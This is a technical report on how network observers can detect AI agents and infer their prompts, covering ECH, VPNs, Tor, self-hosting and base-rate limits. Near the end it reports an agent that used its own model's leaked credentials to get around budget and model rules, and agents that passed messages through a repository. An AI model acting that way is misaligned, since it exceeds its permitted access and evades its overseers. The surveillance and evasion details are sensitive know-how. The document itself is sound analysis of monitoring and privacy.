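| Shared delivery-network address | Link between the address and one service | Server name (without ECH), sizes, timing | The delivery network |
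| VPN | Destinations and the boundaries between connections | The VPN's address, total volume, most timing | The VPN operator and the networks beyond it |
| Tor | Destinations and exact message sizes | Approximate volume, most timing, usually the use of Tor | The last relay, which doesn't know the user |
| API aggregator | Which company runs the model | The aggregator's name, request sizes, timing | The aggregator, in plaintext |
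| Company gateway | Which employee or program made a call | The gateway's combined traffic | The gateway's operator, in plaintext |

### Encrypted lookups

Encrypted DNS sends lookups to the resolver over an encrypted connection, so an internet provider that doesn't run the resolver can no longer read them. The resolver still reads every name. Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues report in *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello* that Firefox's default encrypted resolver belongs to Cloudflare. If Cloudflare also serves the site, one company sees both the lookup and the connection.

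Without encryption, a server's name is visible first in the DNS lookup and then in the ClientHello, the message that opens a TLS connection. Encrypted DNS protects only the lookup and Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) protects only the ClientHello, so a client must use both to hide the name from an observer.

### How ECH works

The standard by Rescorla and colleagues sets out the following steps:

1. The operator of the front server, usually a content-delivery network, publishes an encryption key and a harmless "public name" in DNS. The client fetches them before it connects.
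2. The client writes two ClientHello messages. The inner one contains the real server name, and the outer one contains the public name.
3. The client pads the inner message, encrypts it with the published key and sends it inside the outer one.
4. The front server decrypts the inner message. It then completes the connection itself or forwards the message to a separate server that does. In the second arrangement, the front server learns the name but cannot read the traffic.
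5. The answering server confirms success by setting eight bytes of its reply to a value that only someone who knows the inner message can check. To anyone else they look random.
6. If decryption fails, the server answers under the public name and can supply fresh keys. The client sends no requests over that connection but may try again.

The protection from Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) depends on the size of the anonymity set, which is the group of sites that share a front server and its key. If a site has its own key, the set has one member and ECH hides nothing. A popular model service gets far more traffic than most other sites in its set, so even in a set of a million sites, an observer who guesses that service has a better than one-in-a-million chance of being right.

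Browsers also send a dummy ECH field when they have no key, so the field alone doesn't show that a client is hiding a name. But genuine use is still obvious, as Ristić (2026) points out in *ECH Is Done, But Can We Make It Work?*, because Cloudflare's ECH connections all show the public name cloudflare-ech.com. This makes them easy to block, and Russia does so, according to Hajda and colleagues.

ECH hides the server name but doesn't change the traffic that follows. Lipcsey-Magyar and colleagues separated malware from harmless software with an F1 score of 98.1% using only packet sizes, counts and timing, none of which ECH hides. The score was 54.8% when the classifier had to identify which of 101 programs or malware families produced the traffic. An observer who can't see the server name may therefore still recognize a broad kind of traffic but have trouble naming the program.

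### How widely is ECH used?

The IETF published ECH as a Proposed Standard in March 2026, after about eight years of development. The major browsers support it, though Safari had it switched off by default early in the year. On the server side, Ristić found in April that only Cloudflare supported it. Vercel, a web-hosting company, has also announced support, starting in the US with a limited number of top-level domains.

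In February 2025, Hajda and colleagues scanned 13.4 million domains and found ECH keys for 1.1 million (8.2%). Cloudflare served 99.99% of these. In July 2025, 15.6% of responsive domains on a list of the million most popular had keys. About one in five Firefox users made at least one ECH connection a day, but most of their connections didn't use ECH. Firefox made about 180 million genuine ECH connections a day and more than 60 billion with a dummy ECH field. These counts leave out QUIC, which carries a large share of AI traffic.

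There is little sign that the main model services support Encrypted Client Hello (ECH). In November 2026, tests on defo.ie, a site that checks for ECH, found no ECH keys for chatgpt.com or google.com. The addresses listed for chatgpt.com belong to Cloudflare, so using Cloudflare doesn't guarantee ECH. Cloudflare turned it on by default only for customers on its free plan. The published November tests don't include the host names programs use to reach the main providers' models, so whether those endpoints support ECH is unconfirmed.

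Whether a company's main website uses Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) doesn't show whether its subdomains do. Hajda and colleagues loaded 150,778 sites that advertised ECH and found 5,207 where the main domain used it but at least one subdomain never did. "api" was the third most common label among these subdomains, after "www" and "cdn".

The agent's own software has to support ECH too. Programs written in Python or Node.js normally rely on OpenSSL, an encryption library that added ECH support only in version 4.0, released in 2026. Ristić expects that release to take years to spread through operating systems. Even then, programs built on OpenSSL won't necessarily use ECH. Many agents therefore probably still send the server name in plain text, even to sites that support ECH.

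An agent that browses the web can also expose host names through the scripts and images that pages fetch from other companies. Because of these fetches, only 0.26% of the page loads in the study kept every host name hidden. If a research agent contacted 100 domains typical of the popular sites in the July scan, about 84 would have no ECH key, and their names would remain visible.

### What an address still reveals

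ECH conceals a service only if the service's IP address doesn't identify it. Anthropic's *IP addresses* page lists the fixed ranges where the company receives connections, including 1,536 IPv4 addresses. An observer who sees traffic to one of these addresses knows it is going to Anthropic, even if the server name is encrypted.

Other services are harder to identify this way. Canale and Soulis tested agents with the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, OpenRouter and Groq. Only Anthropic's had a dedicated address range, while the other four were behind shared delivery networks. Five services are too few to estimate a general rate, and a provider can change its hosting at any time.

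A set of addresses can identify a website even when no single address does. In *Domain Name Encryption Is Not Enough*, Hoang, Niaki and colleagues (2021) identified 84% of more than 200,000 websites from destination addresses alone, assuming that everyone used encrypted DNS and ECH. This was possible because most pages load material from several domains. The finding applies to the sites a browsing agent visits, but usually not to a call to a model, which tends to go to a single address.

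Addresses can also expose agents that run on a model provider's servers. Anthropic publishes the address ranges its services use for outgoing requests, such as calls to remote MCP servers. Someone monitoring the network near the tool server could recognize those requests as Anthropic's, but couldn't tell from the address which customer's agent had caused them.

For an intelligence agency, hidden server names mostly make it harder to decide which traffic to keep. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026) examines agencies that store encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later with a quantum computer. It estimates that storing a selected 1% of global traffic would cost around a billion dollars, which a major state could easily afford. To select that 1% with little computing power, the agency needs addresses and server names. If ECH hides the names on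 a shared delivery network, the agency would have to use statistical classifiers, which need more computing power and make more mistakes, or store everything the network carries.

### What a VPN hides

A VPN encrypts all of a device's packets and sends them to one server, which forwards them to their destinations. The user's internet provider sees the VPN server's address rather than the destinations. The VPN operator and its internet provider can see the destinations, although that provider may be unable to tell which user a connection belongs to. Neither can read the prompts, because TLS also encrypts them between the agent and the model.

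Packet sizes and timing survive because a VPN normally forwards each packet at once and changes its length by a predictable amount. WireGuard, a common VPN protocol, rounds each packet up to a multiple of 16 bytes and adds 60 bytes when it runs over IPv4, so every packet from 241 to 256 bytes becomes 316 bytes long. This rounding blurs the length of a single streamed word but has almost no effect on a request of 100 kB. Alhazbi and colleagues, whose timing fingerprints are described earlier, could still recognize models through a VPN.

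Researchers have long classified VPN traffic by its general type. *NetLexicon* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a public collection of VPN and ordinary traffic as one of four tests for a classifier. The classifier receives no IP addresses or port numbers, because a classifier can score well by memorizing them. However, each recording in the collection contains only one kind of activity, which makes it much easier to analyze than a tunnel in normal use.

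On a direct connection, an observer can see an agent's session begin with a DNS lookup, followed by a new connection to the model. A tunnel carries the agent's traffic in the same stream as mail, updates, browser tabs and calls. That stream may stay open all day, and the observer no longer knows which packets belong together.

How much the mixing hides depends on the other traffic in the tunnel. Suppose a video call sends 250 kB per second, with a standard deviation of 30 kB from one second to the next. The first request in the worked example of 20 turns is 40 kB, or 1.3 standard deviations, and the call often varies by that much on its own. The last request is 192 kB, or 6.4 standard deviations, and would stand out if it left within one second. The observer might therefore notice the session only after it had been running for a while, and misjudge when it began. If the only other traffic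 were an occasional check for mail, even the first request would be easy to see.

### What happens to accuracy on the real Tor network?

Tor sends traffic through three relays, usually run by volunteers, with a layer of encryption for each. The first relay has the user's address and the last one, called the exit relay, has the destination, but neither has both. Tor also divides data into cells of equal size, so an observer near the user cannot determine the exact length of each message but can still count and time the cells.

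In the laboratory, this was enough for *Deep Fingerprinting* (Sirinam, Imani and colleagues, 2018) to identify which of 95 sites a browser had opened over Tor, with more than 98% accuracy. The researchers generated the visits themselves, and every visit was to one of those sites.

In *Online Website Fingerprinting* (2022), Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso used traffic from real Tor users instead. They collected it at an exit relay, where they could see the true destinations, and included visits to sites outside the monitored set. Accuracy was above 95% when they monitored 5 popular sites but fell below 80% with 25. The classifier in the laboratory study made far fewer errors with about four times as many sites. The paper concludes that such attacks are probably infeasible in practice for more than a small set of sites.

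An observer looking for agents might need to recognize only a few model services, which would make the task easier. But these experiments tested web pages, which load in much the same way at every visit, while an agent's exchange with a model differs each time. Any estimate of how well an observer could recognize agents over Tor is a guess.

### Aggregators and company gateways

An API aggregator hides the model company's name from the user's internet provider, and may hide the customer from the model company, but it reads everything itself. It hides much less than a VPN, because a well-known aggregator's name shows that the customer uses language models. Less familiar intermediaries are harder to recognize. Canale and Soulis compiled a list of model services with 25 entries for aggregators, 8 for gateways and 7 for relays that offer a model company's service under another name. A search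 based on such a list misses any service that isn't on it. Microsoft acknowledges the same limit in its product for discovering cloud applications, which can't find any outside its catalog of more than 31,000.

With some cloud services, a visible server name may identify the customer as well as the service. For example, Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models, gives customers their own subdomains.

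The traffic pattern might still show which model is behind an aggregator, since the traffic fingerprints Pouryousef and colleagues used didn't depend on server names or addresses. An aggregator that repackages the streamed answer could change those fingerprints, but the benchmark didn't include aggregators, so the effect is unknown.

A company gateway sends out many employees' model calls from one place, so two hundred employees may look like a single heavy user to the company's internet provider. Inside the company, the gateway usually makes agents more visible, because its operator can read the calls and log who made them. If the company rents the gateway as a service, the firm that runs it can do the same.

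Employers can also prevent ECH from hiding names on their own networks. Rescorla and colleagues expect some employers to switch it off on managed devices. Ristić describes how a company can instead remove ECH keys from DNS answers and decrypt the traffic with its own certificate.

### Matching traffic on both sides of a relay

An agency that taps the links on both sides of a relay could compare what enters with what leaves. If x(t) is the number of bytes that enter from one user in second t, and y(t) the number that leave on one outgoing connection, the agency can calculate

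r(δ) = correlation of x(t) with y(t + δ)

for a range of short delays δ, and look for a pair with an unusually high value. An agent's requests come at irregular intervals and in varying sizes, so a long session could be quite distinctive. Rescorla and colleagues acknowledge this kind of matching for front servers that forward ECH connections. Their privacy guarantee assumes that the attacker can't do it, and they leave its prevention outside the standard.

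The first limit is that the agency must record both links at the same time, and they may be in different countries. The second is that false matches increase with the number of pairs compared. Suppose a matching test wrongly accepts one unrelated pair in 10,000. If the agency already suspects that a certain user is behind a certain connection, a match is strong evidence. If it compares that user with 10,000 outgoing connections, it should expect about one false match alongside the true one. Comparing 10,000 users with 10,000 connections means testing 100 million pairs, which would produce about 10,000 false matches.

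More detailed data would reduce these errors, because a three-minute session gives at most a few points of comparison in one-minute flow records but about 180 in a recording with one-second intervals. Delays, dummy traffic and lost packets make matching harder.

Aggregators and gateways open their own connections to model companies and may send several customers' requests over each one, so an outgoing connection need not correspond to a single user. The agency would have to match individual incoming and outgoing requests by size and time. This might work for one agent with steadily growing requests on a quiet gateway, but on a busy aggregator many requests would have similar sizes and times.

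### One session seen four ways

The coding agent in the earlier example makes 20 model calls in a little over three minutes. Its requests grow from 40 to 192 kB and total 2.32 MB. The table shows what the user's internet provider could learn if it records full packets. In the ECH column, the model service shares its address with other sites and the client encrypts its DNS lookups. In the VPN column, other programs are also using the tunnel.

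| | Direct | ECH | VPN | Aggregator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination shown | Model company | Delivery network | VPN server | Aggregator |
| Start of the session | Clear | Clear | Uncertain | Clear |
| Number of requests | About 20 | About 20 | Uncertain | About 20 |
| Growth in request size | Visible | Visible | Partly visible | Visible |
| Websites the agent visits | Visible by name | Visible by name unless they use ECH too | Hidden | Visible by name |

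With a direct connection, the internet provider can tell that the customer uses a language model, and requests that come quickly and keep growing suggest an agent. Connecting through an aggregator hides which company runs the model, but little else.

ECH doesn't change the traffic pattern, but it hides the server name that would lead anyone to examine it. The internet provider would have to look for requests that grow in size among all its customers' connections to the delivery network, which also carry traffic such as photo uploads and backups. If the agent used Anthropic's API instead, the IP address would still identify the company, so the provider would lose almost no information.

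Of the four, only the VPN hides both the agent's visits to websites and its calls to the model. WireGuard's extra 60 bytes per packet would increase the 2.32 MB of requests by only about 4%, so the internet provider could still measure their volume, but it would first have to separate them from the tunnel's other traffic. It would then have only sizes and timing to distinguish the agent from other programs that send data in bursts.

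## Does running the model on one's own hardware hide the agent?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, without a model provider. An agent that uses a model this way never contacts a provider's endpoint, so an observer loses the sign that best narrows a search for agents. The agent still connects to websites, databases and other outside tools over the public network, and if it searches the web, these connections can reveal a good deal about what its owner asked.

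### Three places to run the model

When the agent and the model run on one machine, prompts and answers pass between two local programs, so the owner's internet provider sees only the agent's traffic to outside tools. A cloud operator sees that traffic only if it hosts one of those tools, and then the agent looks like any other visitor from a home or office address.

A company can also run one model in its own data center for agents on its employees' laptops. The agent and model then communicate over a network again, with the same pattern of sizes and pauses. This traffic stays on the company's network while the employee is in the office. When the employee works from home, it passes through their internet provider, usually inside the company's VPN along with mail and shared files. Without a VPN, the provider can see the name of the company's server, which would reveal the server's purpose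 if it began with "llm", for example.

A company's connection to its own model server may have less protection than one to a commercial service, because the company has to arrange its own padding. Pouryousef and colleagues ran open models on their own server without padding the traffic, so their results apply better to an eavesdropper on a company network than to one who watches a commercial provider's customers.

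A user who rents a cloud machine doesn't have to buy graphics processors, but the cloud operator can observe the agent through its bills and flow logs. The operator also controls the hardware, so it might be able to read prompts in the machine's memory, though that isn't traffic analysis. The user's internet provider sees only a connection to a cloud address, which could belong to almost any kind of service.

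| Set-up | What the internet provider sees | What the cloud operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and model on one private machine | Tools | Only tools it hosts |
| Agent on a laptop, model in a company data center | Tools, and a connection to the company if the employee is elsewhere | Only tools it hosts |
| Agent on a laptop, model on a rented machine | Tools, and a connection to a cloud address | Model connection, rental of graphics processors |
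| Agent and model both on rented machines | The user's session | The user's session, tools, rental of graphics processors, and the model connection if the two machines are separate |

An observer may be able to find a self-hosted agent through some of the tools it uses. Jeong and colleagues, whose study of local research agents is the main evidence on this subject, note that such agents often search through services such as Tavily, which sells web access for AI agents. A connection to such a service suggests an AI program even when no model endpoint appears in the traffic. An agent that uses an ordinary search engine doesn't provide this clue.

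### Guessing the question from the websites

Jeong and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) asked what an internet provider could learn from the traffic of a research agent that runs locally. Their observer sees which domains the agent contacts, the order and times of the visits, and the amount of data, but not which pages the agent opened or what they contained. It tries to write a prompt equivalent to the user's from the list of domains.

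An observer has no collection of real users' prompts to learn from, so the researchers made a substitute. They took 163 search tasks from three public collections created for search engine research, ran agents on them, and stored each prompt with the list of domains it produced. They kept 20 tasks from each collection for testing. Because some prompts were too vague to cause much browsing, the researchers added detail and told the agent to visit at least five different pages.

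The attack doesn't require fine-tuning a model. The researchers showed GPT-4o five lists of domains with their prompts, then a new list, and asked it to write the missing prompt. This generally worked better than fine-tuning on the same data, probably because there were so few examples. Qwen 2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters, did about as well as GPT-4o, so an observer could run the attack on their own hardware.

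To score the guesses, the team reduced each prompt to one or more triplets:

(intent, source type, entity)

A request to compare digital nomad visas in Italy and Spain might become the triplet (compare, visa process, Italy and Spain). GPT-4 then compared the triplets of the real and guessed prompts and gave four scores between 0 and 1. The table shows the results for the agent GPT Researcher on 20 prompts, when the observer saw all or only some of the domains.

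| What the score compares | All domains | 40% | 20% | 10% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the request | 0.770 | 0.765 | 0.725 | 0.610 | 0.345 |
| Type of website or service | 0.735 | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.555 | 0.410 |
| Exact subject | 0.520 | 0.515 | 0.475 | 0.395 | 0.275 |
| Level of detail | 0.640 | 0.650 | 0.615 | 0.485 | 0.315 |

The paper's claim to recover "over 73%" of the functional and domain knowledge in prompts matches the first two scores in the "All domains" column, which are average similarity scores, not the percentage of prompts recovered. The standard for a successful guess is also fairly loose. In one of the paper's examples, "How do work visas differ across southern Europe?" counts as a successful guess at the request about Italian and Spanish visas because it would send an agent to similar sites. An observer would often learn what kind of help the user wanted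 but miss the precise subject.

The scores also lack a useful baseline, which would be the score of a guess made without any traffic. With 2% of the domains, which is one or two out of about 70, the attack still scored 0.345 for purpose. Some of the 0.770 may just reflect that many research prompts are requests to learn about something or to compare things.

GPT-4o relied mostly on its general knowledge of websites, scoring 0.665 for purpose and 0.630 for type of website even without example prompts. The main scores come from domain names alone, and adding visit times lowered them slightly, to 0.725 and 0.695. Padding messages or disguising their timing would therefore do little against this attack.

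### Does an open model reveal less than a commercial one?

The researchers repeated the test with open models in place of the GPT-4 models behind GPT Researcher. The score for purpose fell from 0.770 to 0.735, and the score for type of website rose from 0.735 to 0.745. The differences were just as small on the other two collections, and with 20 prompts per test, they could easily be chance. Running an open model on one's own hardware keeps the prompt from a model provider, but an observer of the agent's browsing learns about as much as before.

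The agent's design mattered more. Two other open-source agents, AutoGen and Browser Use, scored only 0.54 to 0.57 for purpose. The subject of the tasks also mattered. GPT Researcher's score fell to 0.585 on a collection of tasks from specialized fields. The 73% figure therefore comes from the agent that revealed the most, tested on one of the more favorable collections.

A stronger local model might leave fewer traces. Jeong and colleagues left out some larger open models, partly because these often answered from their own knowledge instead of searching the web. Their experiments don't show how much a user of such a model would reveal.

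### What the attack takes for granted

The observer in this study can read every domain name, which means the user isn't using a VPN, Tor, encrypted DNS or ECH. Hiding a few names would hardly help, because the attack lost little accuracy when the observer saw only a fifth of the domains. Encrypting server names with ECH would probably still leave enough of the trace readable, because most popular domains don't offer it yet. If the user had a VPN, its operator could run the attack instead of the internet provider.

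The study also skips a difficult step by assuming that the observer already knows a research agent is running and has separated its whole session from other traffic. The researchers argue that an agent is easy to isolate because it visits 70 to 140 domains in a short time, but they didn't test this against people who open many tabs or against conventional web crawlers. The upper end of that range comes from AutoGen, whose count includes advertisers and trackers. GPT Researcher averaged 65 to 78 domains per prompt.

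The traces behind the main results were cleaner than real traffic. GPT Researcher doesn't record packets, so the team extracted the domains from the agent's log of the pages it visited. A network observer would also record traffic from advertisements, trackers and everything else the household does online. The researchers suggest filtering out well-known advertising domains and packets smaller than 7 kB. Scores were lower on AutoGen's noisier traces, but AutoGen also browses differently, so the noise may not be the cause.

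### Inferring who the user is

A second experiment tested whether a week of browsing reveals personal traits. It used 35 invented people, each with 32 traits such as age, religion, occupation and political views. For each person, GPT-4o wrote 21 to 35 prompts, spread over seven sessions, that together stated or implied five chosen traits. AutoGen carried out the prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed all 32 traits from the domains.

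The team counted a trait as recovered if the guess scored above 0.7 for similarity to the truth. The attack typically recovered 6 to 10 traits per person after three sessions and 12 to 14 after seven, when the best case was 19. An internet provider that keeps a customer's records for months could have far more sessions to use, if it could link them to one person.

The most accurate guesses concerned health insurance (0.98), veteran status (0.90) and employment (0.88). These scores are hard to interpret, because most American adults have health insurance and are not veterans. If the invented people resemble the population, an observer could do well on both traits by always guessing the common answer. The researchers say even their weaker results, such as 0.66 to 0.70 for political views and income, are well above random, but comparing them with that simple strategy would be more informative.

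The five traits in each person's prompts usually scored higher than the other traits, though those often exceeded 0.5 too. This suggests the domains carried some personal information. It is uncertain how much they would reveal about a real user, who doesn't write prompts to express chosen traits.

### Decoys and shorter browsing trails

Jeong and colleagues tested a defense in which the agent also researches questions that the user never asked. A prompt about Swahili food might run alongside a decoy about Italian cuisine. The user receives only the answer to the real prompt, but the observer sees both sets of domains mixed.

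With five decoys for each real prompt, the score for purpose fell from 0.770 to 0.565 and the score for type of website fell from 0.735 to 0.590. The researchers report an average reduction of 29%, which matches the average drop across six measures: the four triplet scores in the table and two general ratings of how similar the prompts are. One of those ratings fell by 58%, which raises the average. The four triplet scores alone fell by an average of 23%.

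Five decoys turn one research task into six, so an agent that would have contacted 70 domains might contact about 400. On private hardware, all six tasks have to share the same processor. The benefit for personal traits was smaller. Decoys written for an invented person with conflicting traits cut median accuracy by 24% for work-related traits and 8% for demographic traits, and had no effect on habits and lifestyle.

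Visiting fewer sites seems to be a more efficient defense than adding decoys. When the researchers kept only a tenth of the domains, a language model rated the resulting reports 8.54 for usefulness, compared with 8.55 for the full set. The attack's score for purpose fell to 0.610, about as low as with one decoy, but the agent produced less traffic, whereas decoys add to it. An agent could reveal even less by relying on broad sources such as Wikipedia, whose domain name gives almost no clue to the question. The researchers still conclude that only network-level protection, such as a VPN or an anonymity system, is robust.

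### An agent that works only on local files

If a local agent sorts a folder of invoices with a local model and local tools, the work produces no network traffic, so an observer has nothing to classify. Any network traces come from installing and maintaining the software.

The model itself is the largest of these. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in early December 2026, has 3 trillion parameters, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. In a compressed format with 4 bits per parameter, the download would be

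3,000,000,000,000 × 4 / 8 = 1.5 TB

which takes about 3 hours and 20 minutes on a connection of 1 gigabit per second. Few households download that much in an evening, and the server name would show a site that distributes models. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up only 15 GB in the same format and arrives in two minutes, so by size alone it could be a film or a game.

Updates to the agent, the model-serving program and the graphics drivers also leave traces. The name of an update server may identify a product, but not what the user does with it, since someone who only chats with a local model needs most of the same software. Agent tools come from package registries, which record the address of each download. A registry's operator can see which tool the user installed, but the internet provider can see only that the user contacted the registry and how much data arrived.

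These traces appear only occasionally, and a careful owner can avoid them by downloading the files elsewhere and carrying them over on a disk. A coding agent is harder to keep offline because it may work on local files for an hour and then install a missing package or upload its changes, as a human programmer would.

### How often do agents act on outside systems?

A census of MCP tools gives some idea of how many agents could work offline. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted the tools by whether they read data (perception), analyze it (reasoning) or change something (action). Stein used download counts as a proxy for use, but could match them to only about a fifth of the servers.

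| Type of tool | Share of downloads | Example that can stay local | Example that uses the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 64.8% | Editing a file | Sending an email |
| Perception | 31.7% | Reading a file | Searching the internet |
| Reasoning | 3.3% | Doing a calculation | Checking a website's accessibility |

Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of monthly downloads over the 16 months. These tools sometimes work on outside systems, but editing a local file also counts as an action, and searching the web doesn't, so the census doesn't show what share of agent work crosses a network.

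Stein attributes the increase mainly to general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. An agent with a browser can contact any site, and many of these agents presumably do. But servers for software development and other IT work made up 90% of downloads, and much of that work concerns files on the programmer's own machine.

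Downloads are an imperfect measure of use because they count installations, not how often agents call the installed tools. The method also credits each download to every tool on the server. Just 13 servers account for 79% of the downloads from one of the two registries, so one wrong classification could noticeably change the shares. The counts also mostly leave out remote servers, which agents can reach only over a network, so the census probably understates how much agents depend on outside connections.

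### How good an agent can one run at home?

Open-weight models are now only months behind closed ones, so self-hosting can conceal useful work. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by taking the best open-weight model's score on a general index and finding the first day a public closed model had matched it. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows every day until a new open model appears, and Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out in November.

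Other general measures give similar results. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. For agents, the most relevant comparison may be the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. Closed models' task length doubled every 5.5 months, so the best closed model could handle tasks about

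2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long. When the closed model manages 12 hours, the open one manages about 7.

The lag is longer for some skills. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, put open models 4 to 7 months behind in cyberattack and defense tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of 6 to 7 months for the same field. All these comparisons use public models, and the companies' unreleased ones may be further ahead.

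Hardware is a greater obstacle to hiding an agent. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up 1.5 TB, about twelve times the memory of a 128 GB laptop. Smaller models are less capable but have improved quickly. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be longer, because developers often tune small models for particular tests. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports that the top score on another general index among models that fit on a 128 GB MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 between May 2024 and May 2026.

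The most private arrangement, running everything on one ordinary computer, therefore means using a weaker model. Someone who wants an agent close to the best available has to buy a server or rent one from a cloud operator.

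## Could traffic analysis find undeclared agents among millions of connections?

A detector that does well in a laboratory would raise mostly false alarms if an internet provider ran it on every customer, because the agents worth looking for are rare. Better detectors would raise fewer false alarms, but they still couldn't distinguish undeclared agents from declared ones, because nothing in an agent's traffic shows whether its owner has declared it.

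### The base-rate calculation

Suppose an internet provider serves 10 million home and office connections, and 1 in 10,000 carries traffic from the kind of agent an investigator wants to find. Suppose also that the detector flags 90% of the connections with such an agent (its recall) and 1% of those without one (its false-alarm rate).

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines with a target agent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
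| Other lines | 99,990 | 9,899,010 | 9,999,000 |

Precision is 900/100,890, or 0.9%, so the investigator gets 111 false alarms for every agent found. If each alarm took half an hour to check, the list would keep one person busy for about 28 years. In general, with base rate b, recall r and false-alarm rate f,

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

For half of its alarms to be correct, the detector could raise only 900 false ones, a false-alarm rate of about 0.009%, or 1 in 11,000. For 90% of them to be correct, the rate would have to be about 0.001%.

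No published test has shown that a detector can find undeclared agents among millions of ordinary connections. Even the best Whisper Leak results, which are for detecting topics rather than agents, don't rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 0.13%, about 14 times the limit of 0.009%. To show that it meets this limit, a detector would have to process about 33,000 samples without a false alarm, and the samples would have to represent everything people do online.

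### Does it help to watch for longer?

The provider could run the detector every day and report only the lines that trigger it every time. How much this helps depends on whether the errors are independent, meaning that a false alarm on Monday doesn't make one on Tuesday more likely. The table compares independent errors with a case in which a tenth of the false alarms come from lines that trigger the detector every day.

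| Alarms required | Agents found | False alarms, independent errors | Precision | False alarms, a tenth recurring | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| 2 days | 810 | 1,000 | 45% | 10,810 | 7.0% |
| 3 days | 729 | 10 | 99% | 10,006 | 6.8% |

Recurring errors are much more realistic, because a household tends to run the same software from day to day. A script that translates documents every night will look like an agent every night. In this example, the third day lowers precision slightly, because the detector misses more agents while the recurring false alarms remain. Misses can recur too, for instance if an agent always uses a VPN.

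Other evidence about a line helps more than another day of the same traffic. The effect of an alarm is easiest to see in odds:

odds after an alarm = odds before × recall / false-alarm rate

When this detector flags a line, the odds that the line runs the agent rise 90-fold. For a random line, the odds start at 1 to 9,999 and end at about 1 to 111. Suppose instead that an investigation has already produced a list of 200 lines, 50 of which run the agent. The odds for a line on that list start at 1 to 3 and rise to 30 to 1. The detector flags 45 agents and one or two other lines, for a precision of about 97%.

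Narrowing the search by destination may help less than expected. Suppose the provider first selects the million lines that contact a model service, and all 1,000 target agents are among them. If the false-alarm rate on these lines is still 1%, precision rises from 0.9% to 8%. But if all the false alarms in the original search came from these lines, their false-alarm rate is 10%, and precision stays at 0.9%.

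### Why "undeclared" is not a property of traffic

The calculation so far assumes that the detector can tell target agents from all other agents. If permitted agents produce the same traffic, even a perfect agent detector will flag them. If 2% of the lines run a permitted agent, the detector would flag 201,000 lines, of which 1,000 run the target agent. Its precision would be 0.5%, lower than that of the imperfect detector above.

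Whether an agent is undeclared depends on a record separate from the traffic, such as a public register, a contract or an employer's approval list. Two agents could produce identical traffic even if only one of them is on record, so an investigator needs the record and a way to match its entries to connections.

A company can compare the agents running on its own laptops with the ones it has approved. According to *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026), a large customer of the security firm CrowdStrike switched on agent discovery and found 18,000 agents on its machines, although it had approved only 300. The 18,000 came from software on the machines and the 300 from the company's own records. CrowdStrike's president presented the figures while introducing a product that addresses the problem, so they may not be typical. The agents may also have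 been unapproved only because nobody had asked for permission.

No comparable list exists for the internet as a whole. In a study of how to detect agents that carry out cyberattacks, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) write that agent activity is often indistinguishable from anonymous software traffic. They propose giving agents a persistent identifier that a registry would issue, update and revoke. For example, a hospital's agent for insurance claims could present a signed token that names the hospital, the model and the actions the agent may take.

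The proposal would mainly help the services that agents contact. An agent would normally send its token inside an encrypted connection, where an internet provider couldn't read it. A missing token would be weak evidence until most permitted agents had one. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect that agents running on an attacker's own model will usually remain unidentified. They suggest starting with critical infrastructure, whose operators could require identifiers from outside agents.

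Even a declared agent can do something its declaration doesn't cover. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI agents that used a software repository to exchange messages. They were allowed to contact the repository to download packages, so checking their connections against a list of permitted destinations would not have flagged them. An auditor would have needed records of what they did there.

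*RSIGym* (2026), which tests agents on AI research, describes a similar case. An agent running on Claude Opus 5 found the credentials for its own model and used them to reach about 14 models, bypassing the experiment's budget and the rule about which model the agent could learn from. It made 15 successful requests, worth about six cents, before the researchers stopped the run. A separate monitoring agent had detected the requests by reading the agent's actions alongside the services' records. The requests would probably have looked to an on-path observer like a few more of the agent's ordinary model calls.

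### What proposals for verifying AI agreements cover

Most published proposals for checking that governments would comply with an agreement to limit AI are about training large models rather than finding deployed agents. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) deals with rules on large-scale training. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect unauthorized training and data centers, including satellite images, customs data and inspections. None of the ten is traffic analysis. A large data center is also far easier to detect than an agent, because it gives off heat and draws a lot of power, while an agent may be one program on a rented machine.

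In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) likewise concentrate on locating chips, ruling out large training runs and checking the results of model evaluations. They call monitoring all use of a deployed model critical to many policy goals but difficult, because inspectors would have to know about every copy of the model. They suggest securing the model inside a data center and monitoring the building closely. One of their more promising methods for preventing secret training limits the data that can enter or leave a group of chips. The group then can't join a training run spread over several sites, but it can still answer text prompts, so agents could keep running on it.

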